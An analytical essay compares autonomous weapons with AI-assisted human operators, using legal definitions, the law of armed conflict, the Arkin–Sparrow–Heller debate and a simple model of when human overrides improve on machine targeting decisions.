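# Does Better Machine Perception Favor Autonomous Weapons or AI-Assisted Humans?

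## Autonomous weapons, AI-assisted humans and the options between them

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Such weapons are older than modern artificial intelligence. Landmines fit the definition, and so do the automatic guns that many navies use against incoming missiles. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radar emitters since the early 1990s. The newer development is in machine perception, which means detecting, classifying and tracking objects and people from sensor data. Software trained on large collections of images can now pick out vehicles, weapons and people in live video, and armies are putting it into drones, munitions and command posts.

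Advocates of autonomous weapons argue that machines that perceive more than soldiers do would kill fewer civilians. But the same software could show a person what it has detected and leave the decision to that person. The alternative to an autonomous weapon is then an AI-assisted human, and there are several ways to divide the work between the human and the software. These differ in who selects the target, who can still stop the attack, and how much time and radio contact they need.

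### What counts as an autonomous weapon

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines an autonomous weapon as one that applies force when its sensor readings (heat, shape, speed, an electromagnetic signal) match a generalized "target profile". The person who activated it therefore cannot know in advance exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The definition does not require AI, and it covers mines and some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find something to dive on. It excludes software that advises a human and weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in locking on to a target that a person has already chosen.

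US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (DoD, 2023) similarly defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator can override. The directive also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which may find, track and prioritize targets and time the shot, provided that an operator has selected the "individual targets or specific target groups". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not.

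That allowance for groups leaves unclear what happens when a group breaks up. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is uncertain whether the swarm may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and whether a human has really selected them.

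A second difficulty is that the same machine can fall into different categories depending on how its owner uses it. The American company Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril has marketed them with an operator supervising, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target, according to Just Security. Sources also define "semi-autonomous" differently. DoD uses it for weapons that attack only what an operator has selected, while the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) uses it for weapons that act under supervision. A White House memorandum of June 2026 gave DoD 90 days to review and update its directive.

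Here, a weapon is autonomous if its user operates it so that, once activated, it selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. An Altius drone therefore counts as autonomous when a human only supervises it, but not when it waits for human approval to attack.

### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Who selects the target | Who can stop the attack | Time needed | Communications needed |
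|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operation | A human operator | The operator | Enough to watch and decide | A continuous link, with video one way and commands the other |
| Decision support | A human, with help from software that detects, ranks or recommends | The human who decides, and whoever controls the weapon | Enough to check the software's output against other evidence | Links from the sensors to the human and from the human to the weapon or its crew |
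| Human authorization | The machine proposes and a human approves | The human, by refusing; after approval, only while a link lasts | Enough for the weapon to wait for an answer | A link at the moment of approval |
| Supervised autonomy | The machine | A human supervisor | Enough to notice an error and intervene before impact | A working link until impact |
| Full autonomy | The machine, within limits that people set beforehand | Nobody | None after activation | None after activation |

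Suppose a utility truck is parked beside a house at the edge of a village. Soldiers in the area carry ammunition in trucks of this kind, and an hour ago men in uniform loaded crates onto this one. The attacking side does not know whether anyone is in the house. Shortly before the attack, a woman and two children come out of the house and climb into the truck.

Under remote operation, a person at a distant station flies the drone, watches the truck on video, judges it to be a target and fires. The American Predator and Reaper work this way. The philosopher Nathan Wood notes in *The Problem with Killer Robots* that neither can make a targeting decision without its operator. The operator can hold fire if she sees the family, but whether she sees them depends on her attention and the quality of the picture. If the link fails before she fires, the drone does not attack.

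With decision support, software searches the drone footage, marks the truck and adds it to a list of possible targets. An officer reads the entry, asks what else anyone knows about the truck and the house, and may then order an aircraft or an artillery unit to attack. The software controls no weapon. The entry can be out of date, because it describes the truck as it was when the camera passed over. The officer learns about the family only if somebody looks again just before the strike.

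Human authorization joins the detection and the weapon in one system. The drone finds the truck, transmits a labeled image with a request to attack, and circles until the operator answers. People often call this having a human "in the loop". Once the operator approves, onboard software can steer the weapon to the chosen target over the last stretch of flight, which is called terminal guidance. Just Security reports that in Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could adjust their flight paths even after losing the radio signal. If the family comes out before the approval, the operator can refuse. But if they come out afterwards and the link is gone, the drone hits the truck with them in it, even though a human approved the attack and had good reason to.

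Under supervised autonomy, or a human "on the loop", the drone selects the truck and attacks it unless the supervisor intervenes. If she looks away, the strike goes ahead, whereas under human authorization it would only be delayed. She has to notice the family, realize that the drone is about to make a mistake and send the abort command before impact. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants Congress to guarantee humans a minimum decision time, argues in an April 2026 paper that the critical variable is the time between a system's failure and the human's correction. Some interceptor drones already work without human approval for each engagement because their targets arrive so fast.

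With full autonomy, a commander activates the drone over the area with a profile for trucks of this shape, and nobody watches what follows. The drone spares the family only if its designers gave it a way to detect people getting into a vehicle and a rule to stop the attack when they do. Because all human judgment has to come beforehand, the ICRC holds that the commander must assess, at activation, every strike the weapon might make anywhere in its area while it is active. The ICRC names utility trucks as a dangerous profile because civilians flee in similar ones.

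*Warfare* calls the difference between the last two arrangements one of degree and gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its zone. The commander can switch it off, but if the gun reacts much faster than he can, he won't be able to stop the first burst. Jamming can also remove human supervision in the middle of a mission. A supervised drone that loses its link becomes fully autonomous until the link returns, unless its designers made it break off the attack when contact ends.

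Most current uses are far from that border. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent, and almost always with a supervisor who can intervene. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief likewise describes full autonomy as rare in the war in Ukraine. However, Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia began to use in February 2025, as able to choose and attack targets without an operator. A Russian drone that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 may also have picked its exact target itself.

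US doctrine points toward more human supervision of AI and less human authorization. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, says that the revised US targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes a future shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. These statements can both be true, since the doctrine's passage is about the future and the official was describing the present.

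### The three legal duties

Whatever the arrangement, the law of armed conflict imposes the same duties on the people who attack the truck.

The principle of distinction requires parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

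Proportionality forbids an attack when the incidental harm to civilians that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.

Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to protect civilians, according to an October 2026 overview in Outlook India. These steps include checking the target beforehand and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

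The ICRC insists that these duties bind human beings and that a commander cannot hand them to a machine. People who use an autonomous weapon therefore still have these duties, but must fulfil them earlier, when they activate the weapon.

### Perception and contextual judgment

Machine perception can establish many facts about the truck, such as its type, whether it is moving, whether people are close by and perhaps whether they are carrying rifles. People can check these facts, so engineers can label thousands of images, train a model on them and count its mistakes.

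The legal duties also require contextual judgment about the legal status and military value of the detected object or person, and about the likely harm to civilians. A camera sharp enough to read the truck's number plate does not settle whether the soldiers are still using the truck or have given it back to its owner, how much its loss would hurt them, or who is in the house.

Better machine perception does not necessarily make it easier to tell who or what may lawfully be attacked, partly because the deciding fact is often not visible in the image. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to take soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a military objective only while it is used this way, and it looks the same the day after. In another ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base loses his protection from attack during the theft if he is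 doing it to help the enemy, but not if he is stealing for his own gain. The two thefts could look identical on video. A soldier laying down his rifle to surrender may also look, to a sensor, like one about to raise it.

Training a system to make legal judgments is also harder than training it to recognize objects. A developer can check whether a picture shows a truck, but finding out whether the truck was a lawful target at that moment may take an investigation, and the investigators may disagree. Proportionality is even harder to judge, because it requires comparing civilian harm with military advantage, and there is no agreed scale for doing so. Without reliable answers to learn from, more images and larger models do not improve these judgments as steadily as they improve object recognition.

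Machines may still be capable of contextual judgment. Software could combine video with intercepted calls and a vehicle's past movements to infer that it is carrying ammunition. The ICRC's view that such assessments are hard to reduce to a formula is a legal position without experimental support. But a demonstration that a system recognizes trucks very well is not evidence that it judges their legal status well, which has to be shown separately.

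Better perception also provides better information for judgment. A sensor that detects three people in the truck may prevent the attack, whether a human or a machine is deciding. How much perception alone can settle depends on the target. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature, so recognizing them correctly settles most of the question of distinction. Correct recognition settles much less for a truck, a hotel or a person. Even when the target is a tank, if it is beside a house, someone or something must still judge whether the attack would be proportionate.

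### What military perception systems do now

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes deep-learning models that recognize weapons, soldiers, tanks and aircraft in real-time sensor feeds, and others that analyze radar, thermal and audio signals. MetaConstellation, a platform from the American company Palantir, combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media. Its vision models detect and track vehicles and structures, and it can alert users when conditions they have set are met. Ukraine's Avengers system similarly searches drone and camera feeds for enemy equipment. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company that has offered its services to Ukraine, claims to hold 10 billion images of faces, 2 billion of them from Russian social media.

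Many of the claims above come from the companies that sell these systems. Wood and colleagues write that journalists often seem to repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny, and they call the overall reliability of Clearview's system unclear. The number of images in a database, or of objects that a system flags in a week, does not measure accuracy. To judge a targeting system, one would want to know how often it marks a civilian truck as military and how often it misses a military one, in the terrain and weather where an army plans to use it. None of these claims includes those error rates or an independent check of them.

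The better-documented findings are about failure. ARI notes that researchers have used pieces of tape on a stop sign to make an image-recognition system classify it, with confidence, as a speed-limit sign. The test was of civilian image recognition, so it shows a weakness in the technique but doesn't give an error rate for any weapon. ARI also reports, citing a podcast interview, that the American Maven system, whose vision software was trained on data on Afghanistan, was of little use in Ukraine until its developers added satellite images of the country. Accuracy measured in one theater may therefore be a poor predictor of accuracy in another.

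Armies run their own tests. The US directive requires realistic trials of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons against adaptive adversaries, with further testing when the system or its environment changes. But much of the design and development of military systems is secret, so an army may have careful measurements of its error rates that outsiders cannot check.

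## The humanitarian argument and what it compares

The roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known advocate of the view that autonomous weapons could spare civilians. He compares them with human soldiers as soldiers actually behave in war. Much of the debate that followed has overlooked the separate question of whether his conclusion also holds against soldiers assisted by the same sensors and software.

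### Arkin's argument

In outline, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Human soldiers often violate the law of armed conflict, because of fear, anger, bias or poor information.
2. A robot need not have these failings.
3. A robot could therefore, someday, tell lawful from unlawful targets more reliably than soldiers do.
4. The standard a weapon has to meet is the performance of human soldiers, not perfection.
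5. If robots would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, armies ought to use them.

*Beyond the Ban* (2022), by Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller, quotes Arkin on soldiers' "dismal record" and on the use of such robots as "a moral requirement". Even an opponent, the philosopher Robert Sparrow, finds Arkin persuasive on the soldiers' record in *Robots and Respect* (2016). Arkin drew on the attitudes and behavior of American soldiers in Iraq.

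Arkin gives several reasons for the second premise. A robot has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can risk destruction to learn more about a target, where a frightened soldier may shoot first. It will have better sensors than human eyes, and it feels no fear, anger or exhaustion. It also avoids what Arkin calls "scenario fulfillment", the tendency to disregard evidence that contradicts what one expected to see. And it can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. Trabucco and Heller list a sixth reason, that a robot working beside soldiers could report their crimes. But that is a benefit of adding a robot to a human team, not a reason to replace the humans.

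The third premise is a forecast, and Arkin concedes that the engineering is difficult. He has proposed an "ethical governor", a software component that would make the weapon follow the relevant rules. Sparrow replies that such a component would not help the weapon recognize objects in a cluttered scene, and that ethics is not a set of clear rules with a clear order of priority. But he accepts that autonomous weapons might prove more reliable than people in submarine warfare, air combat and attacks on air defenses, where there are few civilians and military equipment looks distinctive.

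### Heller and Trabucco on human error

Heller, a professor of international law, and Trabucco, a political scientist, put more weight on the psychology of soldiers. They complain that both camps argue about the limits of machines but hardly anyone examines those of humans. They cite an estimate that human misidentification caused nearly half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire accounted for 24 percent of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 American armored vehicles lost.

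The Gulf War numbers are weaker evidence than they look. They measure the share of American losses caused by American fire, which is high partly because the Iraqis destroyed so few American vehicles. They don't measure how often gunners misidentified the vehicles they looked at.

The psychological research that Trabucco and Heller cite is more useful because it identifies causes. Noise, heat, lack of sleep, time pressure and the threat of harm degrade soldiers' performance. A tank gunner has to identify targets, operate the gun and listen to the commander at once, and dividing attention makes identification less accurate. Gunners who expect to meet the enemy are more likely to take an unknown vehicle for an enemy one. In an experiment by the psychologists Jessica Witt and James Brockmole, people who had the opportunity to use a gun were more likely to classify objects in other people's hands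 as guns.

American soldiers made several of these errors in one case in Afghanistan. They saw people cutting grass with metal sickles and inferred hostile intent because the enemy had attacked in that area before. They mistook the sickles for guns, and they took the farmers for men because they saw no headscarves, which the women were using to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one woman and wounded four others, aged between six and seventeen.

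Trabucco and Heller say that nobody can know without research whether a machine would have done better, and they propose a method. For each legal principle, researchers would list the cognitive tasks that complying with it requires, measure how well machines and soldiers perform each task now, and estimate how much both could improve. The women's safety, for example, depended on somebody recognizing ordinary clothing, the cutting of grass and a sickle. Trabucco and Heller rate machines as strong at observation, improving at recognition and still behind humans at judgment. One of their examples of progress is a security scanner that is nearly 95 percent accurate at detecting weapons on people passing through a doorway. But a doorway is a much easier setting than a field in Afghanistan, and the figure doesn't separate missed weapons from false alarms, the kind of error that would have killed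 the women.

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller writes that it is "only a matter of time" until autonomous weapons comply with the law better than soldiers ever have. He is more cautious in his reply to critics, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), where he calls this a prediction that could be wrong. He also calls his standard "strictly relational", meaning that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if the state can show that the weapon can comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers would. He expects autonomous weapons to meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities.

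### The missing comparison

Suppose that in every 100 strikes, unaided soldiers make 10 wrongful ones, meaning attacks on people or objects that they may not lawfully attack, and an autonomous weapon makes 6. If the army gives the soldiers the weapon's sensors and software as an adviser, they might make 4 wrongful strikes, because they catch some of the machine's mistakes, or 8, because they often ignore it when it is right. Arkin's premises are true in both cases, so a weapon that makes fewer wrongful strikes than unaided soldiers may still make more than assisted soldiers.

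This gap is easy to miss because the fourth premise's baseline for comparison with the weapon is the soldiers of past wars, who did not have the technology that the third premise assumes. Software good enough to replace a soldier's judgment of a target is presumably also good enough to inform it, and an army that can afford the software for weapons can usually afford it for soldiers too.

Trabucco and Heller come close to making the missing comparison, because one step in their method is to ask whether human performance can improve. But the only improvement they discuss is training people out of their biases, which they doubt would work in combat. The known methods require slow, reasoned analysis, and soldiers in a firefight have to rely on intuition. A machine that points out the sickle could help without such training, since the soldier only has to look at the screen and believe what it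 shows. An operator watching from a distance may also have time for the analysis that a soldier under fire can't do. Trabucco and Heller want their research to guide states' spending on autonomous weapons. The same research could show whether spending the money on helping people decide would save more civilians.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who became a defense analyst, argued early on for combining humans and machines. In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (2015), he wrote that the best cognitive systems are "neither human nor machine alone". His model was "centaur" chess, in which a human player uses a chess program to test possible moves. His think tank, the Center for a New American Security, applied the analogy to war, writing that human-machine teams were the best at chess and that "they will be the best in combat as well" (CNAS, 2015). Scharre subtitled his 2016 article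 on the subject *The False Choice of Humans vs. Automation*.

These were predictions, supported by an analogy with a board game. Scharre based them on the view that machines are fast and precise but brittle, meaning that they fail badly outside the conditions they were designed for, whereas humans adapt. He made an exception for major advances in computing methods such as neural networks. Neural networks have advanced enormously since 2015, and most machine perception now uses them, so his argument that teams must be best is weaker than when he made it. The point about the baseline does not depend on that argument, because even if machines have become less brittle, they still need to be compared with the humans they could assist.

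The legal scholar Marta Bo raised a similar objection to Heller's argument in 2024. Heller quotes her as saying that many states are integrating AI through human-machine teams, so the relevant question is how they configure those teams, not whether machines are better than humans. Heller answers that some states, especially poorer ones, will use autonomous weapons to replace soldiers directly, but he agrees that she is right to ask how the weapons will work alongside people.

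### Which of Arkin's advantages an assisted human shares

The fairest comparison for an autonomous weapon is a remote operator who has the same drone, sensors and software but decides on each attack herself. She may be watching the utility truck at the edge of the village. How many of the robot's advantages does she share?

She doesn't need to protect her own life. Her drone is as expendable as an autonomous one, and either can fly low over the truck for a better look at the people around it. She may still feel pressure to shoot early if soldiers on the ground are in danger and depend on her. That pressure wouldn't affect an autonomous drone, although its commander might respond to the same danger by setting it to attack on weaker evidence.

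Better sensors help a human operator as well as an autonomous weapon, provided that what they detect reaches the operator. Sparrow points out that long-range drones send large amounts of data through military satellites and radio, which limits how many an army can fly at once. Software on board can use the full sensor data, while the operator sees only what the link can carry. But the software can also send her a single image and a short message, such as "three people detected in the truck", which together take far less capacity than video. She therefore gets most of the benefit of the full sensor data as long as she has some link.

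Distance removes only some of the emotions that Arkin worries about. The operator doesn't fear for her life and isn't exposed to the heat and noise of battle, but she can still be angry, tired, bored or anxious about her superiors. Sparrow notes that flying Predators and Reapers is extremely boring most of the time, and that fatigue and error remain a significant cause of accidents. An army can relieve a tired operator more easily than a soldier under fire, but it can't make her as free of emotion as a machine. Full autonomy therefore keeps an advantage, at least at the moment of attack. Emotions can still influence an attack earlier, when people write the targeting rules and choose the area. Heller himself insists that an autonomous weapon doesn't decide anything and only carries out what humans have programmed.

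Cognitive biases are harder to count in favor of either autonomous weapons or assisted humans. The operator can fall for scenario fulfillment, as the soldiers in Afghanistan did. Software might help by showing her the evidence against her first impression, but she might dismiss it. Witt and Brockmole's finding may not apply to an operator who sits at a console and holds no gun, or it may apply because she controls a missile. Bo argues that people also pass their biases on to the software when they label its training data and choose its features, and Heller accepts that machines have biases of their own. An assisted human is exposed to both her own biases and the software's. If these lead to different mistakes, the operator and the software can each catch some of the other's, but the operator adds nothing when both mistake a sickle for a rifle.

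The software combines information equally fast whether it reports to an operator or controls the weapon. The operator is slower to act on the result because she needs time to read it and decide. That delay sometimes protects civilians, as when the family comes out of the house while she is still checking, but at other times it leaves her with outdated information.

Only full autonomy removes the influence of a human operator's emotions and biases at the moment of attack. A fully autonomous weapon can also decide faster than a person, work without a communications link and attack more targets than the available operators could review. Of these advantages, only the absence of the operator's emotions and biases is a reason to expect better judgment about the truck. The other three are military advantages, and they help civilians only if the army would otherwise do something more harmful to them.

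### When the human spoils good advice

Heller's best reply to the baseline objection is that assistance does not remove the flaws of the person being assisted. If the machine's recommendations are poor, the human approves its mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. If the recommendations are good, the human may distrust them for no reason and make things worse. Heller concludes that we should want humans in the loop only when we cannot trust autonomous weapons.

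This is a serious objection to the assumption that a team must outperform its members. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, similarly argues that placing a human in front of a machine does not automatically reduce the risks. The assisted human may not even be meaningfully in charge. In *Minotaurs Not Centaurs* (2023), Sparrow and Henschke expect that future teams will more often have AI directing people. They call these teams minotaurs, after the monster with a human body and a bull's head, whereas a centaur has the human part on top.

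But Heller's rule treats trust as all or nothing. A machine that is right about 95 trucks in 100 deserves considerable trust, yet it is still wrong about five. The operator improves on it if her corrections (rightly overruling the machine) outnumber her harmful overrides (wrongly overruling it). She could do this even if she were much less accurate than the machine on average, as long as she noticed some of its five mistakes and mostly left the other 95 decisions alone. If she can't distinguish its mistakes from its correct decisions, Heller is right and the army would do better without her.

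The reply also means that advocates of full autonomy have to show that a person with a good adviser does worse than the adviser alone. Fratricide in 1991 and the shooting of the grass-cutters cannot show this, because those soldiers did not have this kind of assistance. The incidents support only the claim that humans are fallible, which both sides now accept. Testing the comparison takes experiments in which people decide with and without a machine's advice and researchers count both kinds of overruling. Heller agrees that the question is empirical and that nobody can answer it in general terms beforehand.

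### Sparrow's dilemma

Arkin has also suggested a compromise, in which a human operator monitors the robot's ethical reasoning and intervenes when it is about to do something wrong. Others have proposed that the weapon should contact a human whenever its programming cannot resolve a situation. Sparrow objects that a weapon that has to do this loses two of the main military advantages of autonomy, deciding faster than people can and operating where communications are unreliable. The designer must either accept the delay and the need for a communications link or let the weapon make the hard judgments alone.

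This dilemma does not count against human authorization. A weapon that waits for approval still has the sensors, the expendable airframe and the ability to combine information quickly, so it keeps most of the benefits Arkin promised for civilians. The dilemma is a problem for anyone who promises careful human oversight and full military speed in the same weapon. It also narrows the case for full autonomy to situations in which the attacker would lose something important by waiting for an answer. A submarine that has to keep radio silence to avoid detection may be in that situation, but an American drone circling a parked truck for an hour is not.

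Sparrow's second objection is to the weapon that refers only uncertain cases to a person. He argues that a machine needs the same ability to recognize that a case is ethically uncertain as it would need to settle it. That seems too strong for perception, because designers can make an image classifier refer a blurred truck to a person when its confidence score falls below some threshold, without giving it any grasp of ethics. The scores are not always a reliable warning, though, since the system that misread the taped stop sign did so with high confidence. Sparrow's objection is much stronger for contextual judgment. A drone can correctly identify a utility truck with high confidence and have no indication that the army returned it to its owner that morning. A weapon that requires approval for every attack avoids this problem, but it depends on a person to recognize the hard cases.

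### Better than bad soldiers

Sparrow also rejects the fourth premise. He argues that the rule against deliberate or negligent attacks on civilians requires perfect compliance, however often soldiers break it. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by showing that other soldiers kill three. We can demand full compliance from soldiers because they are capable of it. A commander who sends out a machine she expects to break the rules can justify doing so by comparing it with bad soldiers only if the number of dead civilians is all that matters.

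Heller thinks the humanitarian argument outweighs every objection critics have raised. He argues that if an autonomous weapon would kill fewer people unlawfully, rejecting it means preferring more unlawful deaths because humans do the killing. He asks whether the kind of error makes any difference to a dead civilian.

Both arguments have a point, but they apply to different kinds of killing. Sparrow's example involves deliberate or negligent killing, which a lower rate of such killings does not excuse. Much of the evidence that Trabucco and Heller rely on concerns misidentification, some of which happens even when soldiers are careful. Nobody can demand that careful people never make mistakes, so it is reasonable to ask who makes fewer of them. But that comparison has to include AI-assisted soldiers. If they are available and would make four wrongful strikes, choosing an autonomous weapon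 that would make six looks like negligence, even if unaided soldiers would have made ten.

Some defenders of the weapons appeal to civilians' own preferences. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to the much more destructive operations of the Pakistani army. He replies that their consent is coerced, since they can choose only between two threats to their lives and did nothing to bring about either. Human operators flew those drones and decided on the strikes, so if the preference supports anything, it supports remote operation rather than autonomy.

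Legal compliance is also an incomplete measure of how well a weapon protects people. *Handle With Care* (2023) argues that morally wrongful killing on a massive scale is possible even with perfect compliance with the laws of war. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany, 2025) suggests that autonomous weapons could obey every rule and still conflict with the humanitarian ethos behind the rules. For instance, the law generally permits soldiers to kill enemy soldiers who pose no immediate threat, so a count of violations doesn't reflect a human's choice to spare them. The same problem applies to AI-assisted humans, because software that finds them more lawful targets may also lead to more killing.

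### A different weapon, or no attack

An attacker who wants to destroy the truck has options besides an autonomous drone or a human with a good AI adviser. Sparrow notes that whether an attack is proportionate depends partly on what other ways there are to hit the target or achieve the military objective, and on what would happen if nobody attacked at that moment.

If jamming prevents the attackers from keeping a link to a drone over the village, they could shell the truck with unguided artillery, which might also destroy the house. An autonomous drone would probably be safer than artillery for the people inside. But the attackers could also let an operator choose the truck from outside the jammed area and use terminal guidance for the last stretch, or wait until the truck drives toward the front, away from the houses. An advocate who compares the autonomous drone only with artillery makes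 it look better than it is. Critics can also favor the operator unfairly by assuming a perfect link.

Trabucco and Heller note that the law requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their means and methods. They infer that a state will have a legal duty to use autonomous weapons if these would comply with the law better than its soldiers. The same rule favors AI-assisted humans wherever an army can feasibly use them and expects them to cause less civilian harm. Feasibility depends on the time available, the number of targets and the quality of the communications link, so the right baseline for comparison can change within a single battle.

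The option of not attacking matters most when we count deaths over a whole war. If an autonomous weapon halves the number of civilians killed per strike, but the army strikes three times as often because it risks no crews, civilian deaths rise by half. The lower risk can also make a state more willing to go to war in the first place. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons and thinks critics have understated it, because a weapon that kills fewer civilians also makes war politically easier. He replies that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect. Sparrow raises the same objection to remotely operated weapons, which also spare their users any risk, so it applies to AI-assisted operators too. But each of their attacks takes up some of an operator's time, which limits how many the army can make.

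## How human and machine judgments combine into one decision

An operator who reviews a machine's decisions can improve the results only by changing some of those decisions, and some of her changes will be mistakes. Heller expects her to do more harm than good once the machine is trustworthy. Whether he is right depends on how accurate the machine is, how many of its mistakes she corrects and how many of its correct decisions she overturns.

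### When the team beats the machine

Suppose that a machine examines possible targets and decides for each one whether an attack would be lawful. Let a be its accuracy, meaning the share of its decisions that are right. A human reviews every decision. If the machine is wrong, she corrects it with probability c. If it is right, she overrules it anyway with probability o, which is a harmful override. The accuracy of the human-machine team is then

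a + c(1 − a) − o·a

The term c(1 − a) adds the mistakes that she corrects, and o·a subtracts the correct decisions that she spoils. The team is more accurate than the machine only if c(1 − a) is greater than o·a, which is the same as

c/o > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of correct decisions the machine makes for every mistake. It is 4 at 80 percent accuracy, 19 at 95 percent and 99 at 99 percent. The operator can do harm by overriding any correct decision, so as the machine improves, she gets more chances to do harm for each mistake she could catch.

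An operator who corrects 40 percent of a machine's mistakes (c = 0.4) improves on a machine that is 80 percent accurate only if she wrongly overrides less than 10 percent of its correct decisions. That limit falls to about 2.1 percent at 95 percent accuracy and about 0.4 percent at 99 percent. At 99 percent accuracy, the machine makes ten mistakes in 1,000 decisions. She corrects four of them, so the team outperforms the machine alone only if she wrongly overrides no more than three of the 990 correct decisions. In practice, c also tends to fall as machines improve, because people who rarely see a mistake stop looking for one.

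Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a related condition in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* They assume that the machine is more accurate than the human and that the team never departs from an answer on which both agree. The team then beats both of its members exactly when more than half of the human's overrides are right. Even an operator who rarely overrules correct decisions can fail to meet this condition. If a machine is 95 percent accurate, and the operator corrects 40 percent of its mistakes but overrules 4 percent of its correct decisions, then in 1,000 cases she overrules it 58 times and is wrong 38 times.

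If the human is more accurate than the machine, as she may be in contextual judgment, the machine's advice improves on the decisions she would make alone only if it is usually right when it changes her mind.

The formula also assumes only two possible answers, attack or don't attack. If the operator has to choose which of five trucks is carrying the ammunition, she can replace one wrong answer with another. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), a paper on overruling the majority vote of AI models, counts such cases as neither gains nor losses because they don't change the number of right answers.

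Harmful overrides can be common. In an experiment in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people advised by a deception-detection model that was 90 percent accurate were right only 76 percent of the time. They must have overruled at least about 15 percent of the model's correct answers, even if they corrected none of its mistakes.

### Why accuracy is the wrong measure for civilians

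Accuracy weights a wrongful strike and a missed lawful strike equally, but these are very different mistakes for the people living near the target. A human who can only veto strikes reduces the number of wrongful strikes but increases the number of missed lawful ones.

Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 strikes, of which 950 are lawful and 50 are wrongful. The operator can veto a strike but can't add one. She stops 20 of the wrongful strikes (40 percent) and 38 of the lawful ones (4 percent). The team is then right in 932 cases, compared with 950 for the machine alone, so accuracy falls from 95 to 93.2 percent. But wrongful strikes fall from 50 to 30. Someone who judged the arrangement by its accuracy would remove the operator, and 20 more wrongful strikes would go ahead.

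The result is worse if she catches only 20 percent of the wrongful strikes and still stops 38 lawful ones. She prevents ten wrongful strikes, 40 remain, and accuracy falls to 92.2 percent. The army gives up 3.8 lawful strikes for every wrongful one she prevents, up from 1.9. She still does much better than chance, since randomly vetoing 4 percent of all strikes would stop 38 lawful strikes and only two wrongful ones.

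Whether either exchange is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrongful strike is than a lost lawful one. If it is w times as bad, the veto does more good than harm when w·c(1 − a) is greater than o·a. This requires w to exceed 1.9 with the 40 percent catch rate and 3.8 with the 20 percent rate. A higher w also allows more harmful overrides. At 99 percent accuracy and c = 0.4, an operator has to keep them below 0.4 percent to improve accuracy, but the veto still does more good than harm up to about 4 percent if a wrongful strike is ten times as bad. The law doesn't specify w. Judging by accuracy alone amounts to setting it at 1, which few people would choose.

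A missed target can also endanger civilians, so w shouldn't be infinite either. A rocket launcher that survives because of a mistaken veto may later fire on a town. Suppose each wrongful strike would have killed two civilians. The operator who prevents 20 wrongful strikes saves 40 people, so her vetoes increase civilian deaths overall only if the 38 targets she wrongly spared go on to kill more than 40. At the lower catch rate she saves 20 people, and that benefit disappears if the spared targets kill 20, or about one civilian for every two targets.

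Two things reduce the harm from vetoing a lawful strike. First, the veto sometimes saves civilians, because a strike can lawfully kill them as long as the expected harm isn't excessive. Second, many vetoed targets can be attacked later. A truck that stays in the village for a day gives the attacker several more chances, although a mobile launcher may be gone in minutes.

### Comparing the veto with a stricter machine

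An advocate of full autonomy could fairly respond to the veto example by proposing a stricter machine instead of an operator. The machine presumably scores each possible strike by how likely the target is to be lawful, and attacks when the score is above some threshold. If the army is willing to lose 38 lawful strikes to protect civilians, it can raise the threshold until the machine rejects 38 lawful strikes, and the machine will then reject some wrongful ones too. The operator is worth having only if she stops more wrongful strikes than the stricter machine does for the same number of lawful strikes lost.

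The outcome depends on how well the score separates lawful from wrongful strikes. If it separates them well, the higher threshold might remove 25 of the 50 wrongful strikes, more than the operator who catches 20. With a poorer score, the threshold might remove 12. It would then do worse than that operator but better than the one who catches 10, and the army should replace her veto with the threshold. If the score carried no information about legality, the threshold would remove about two wrongful strikes, the same as a random veto.

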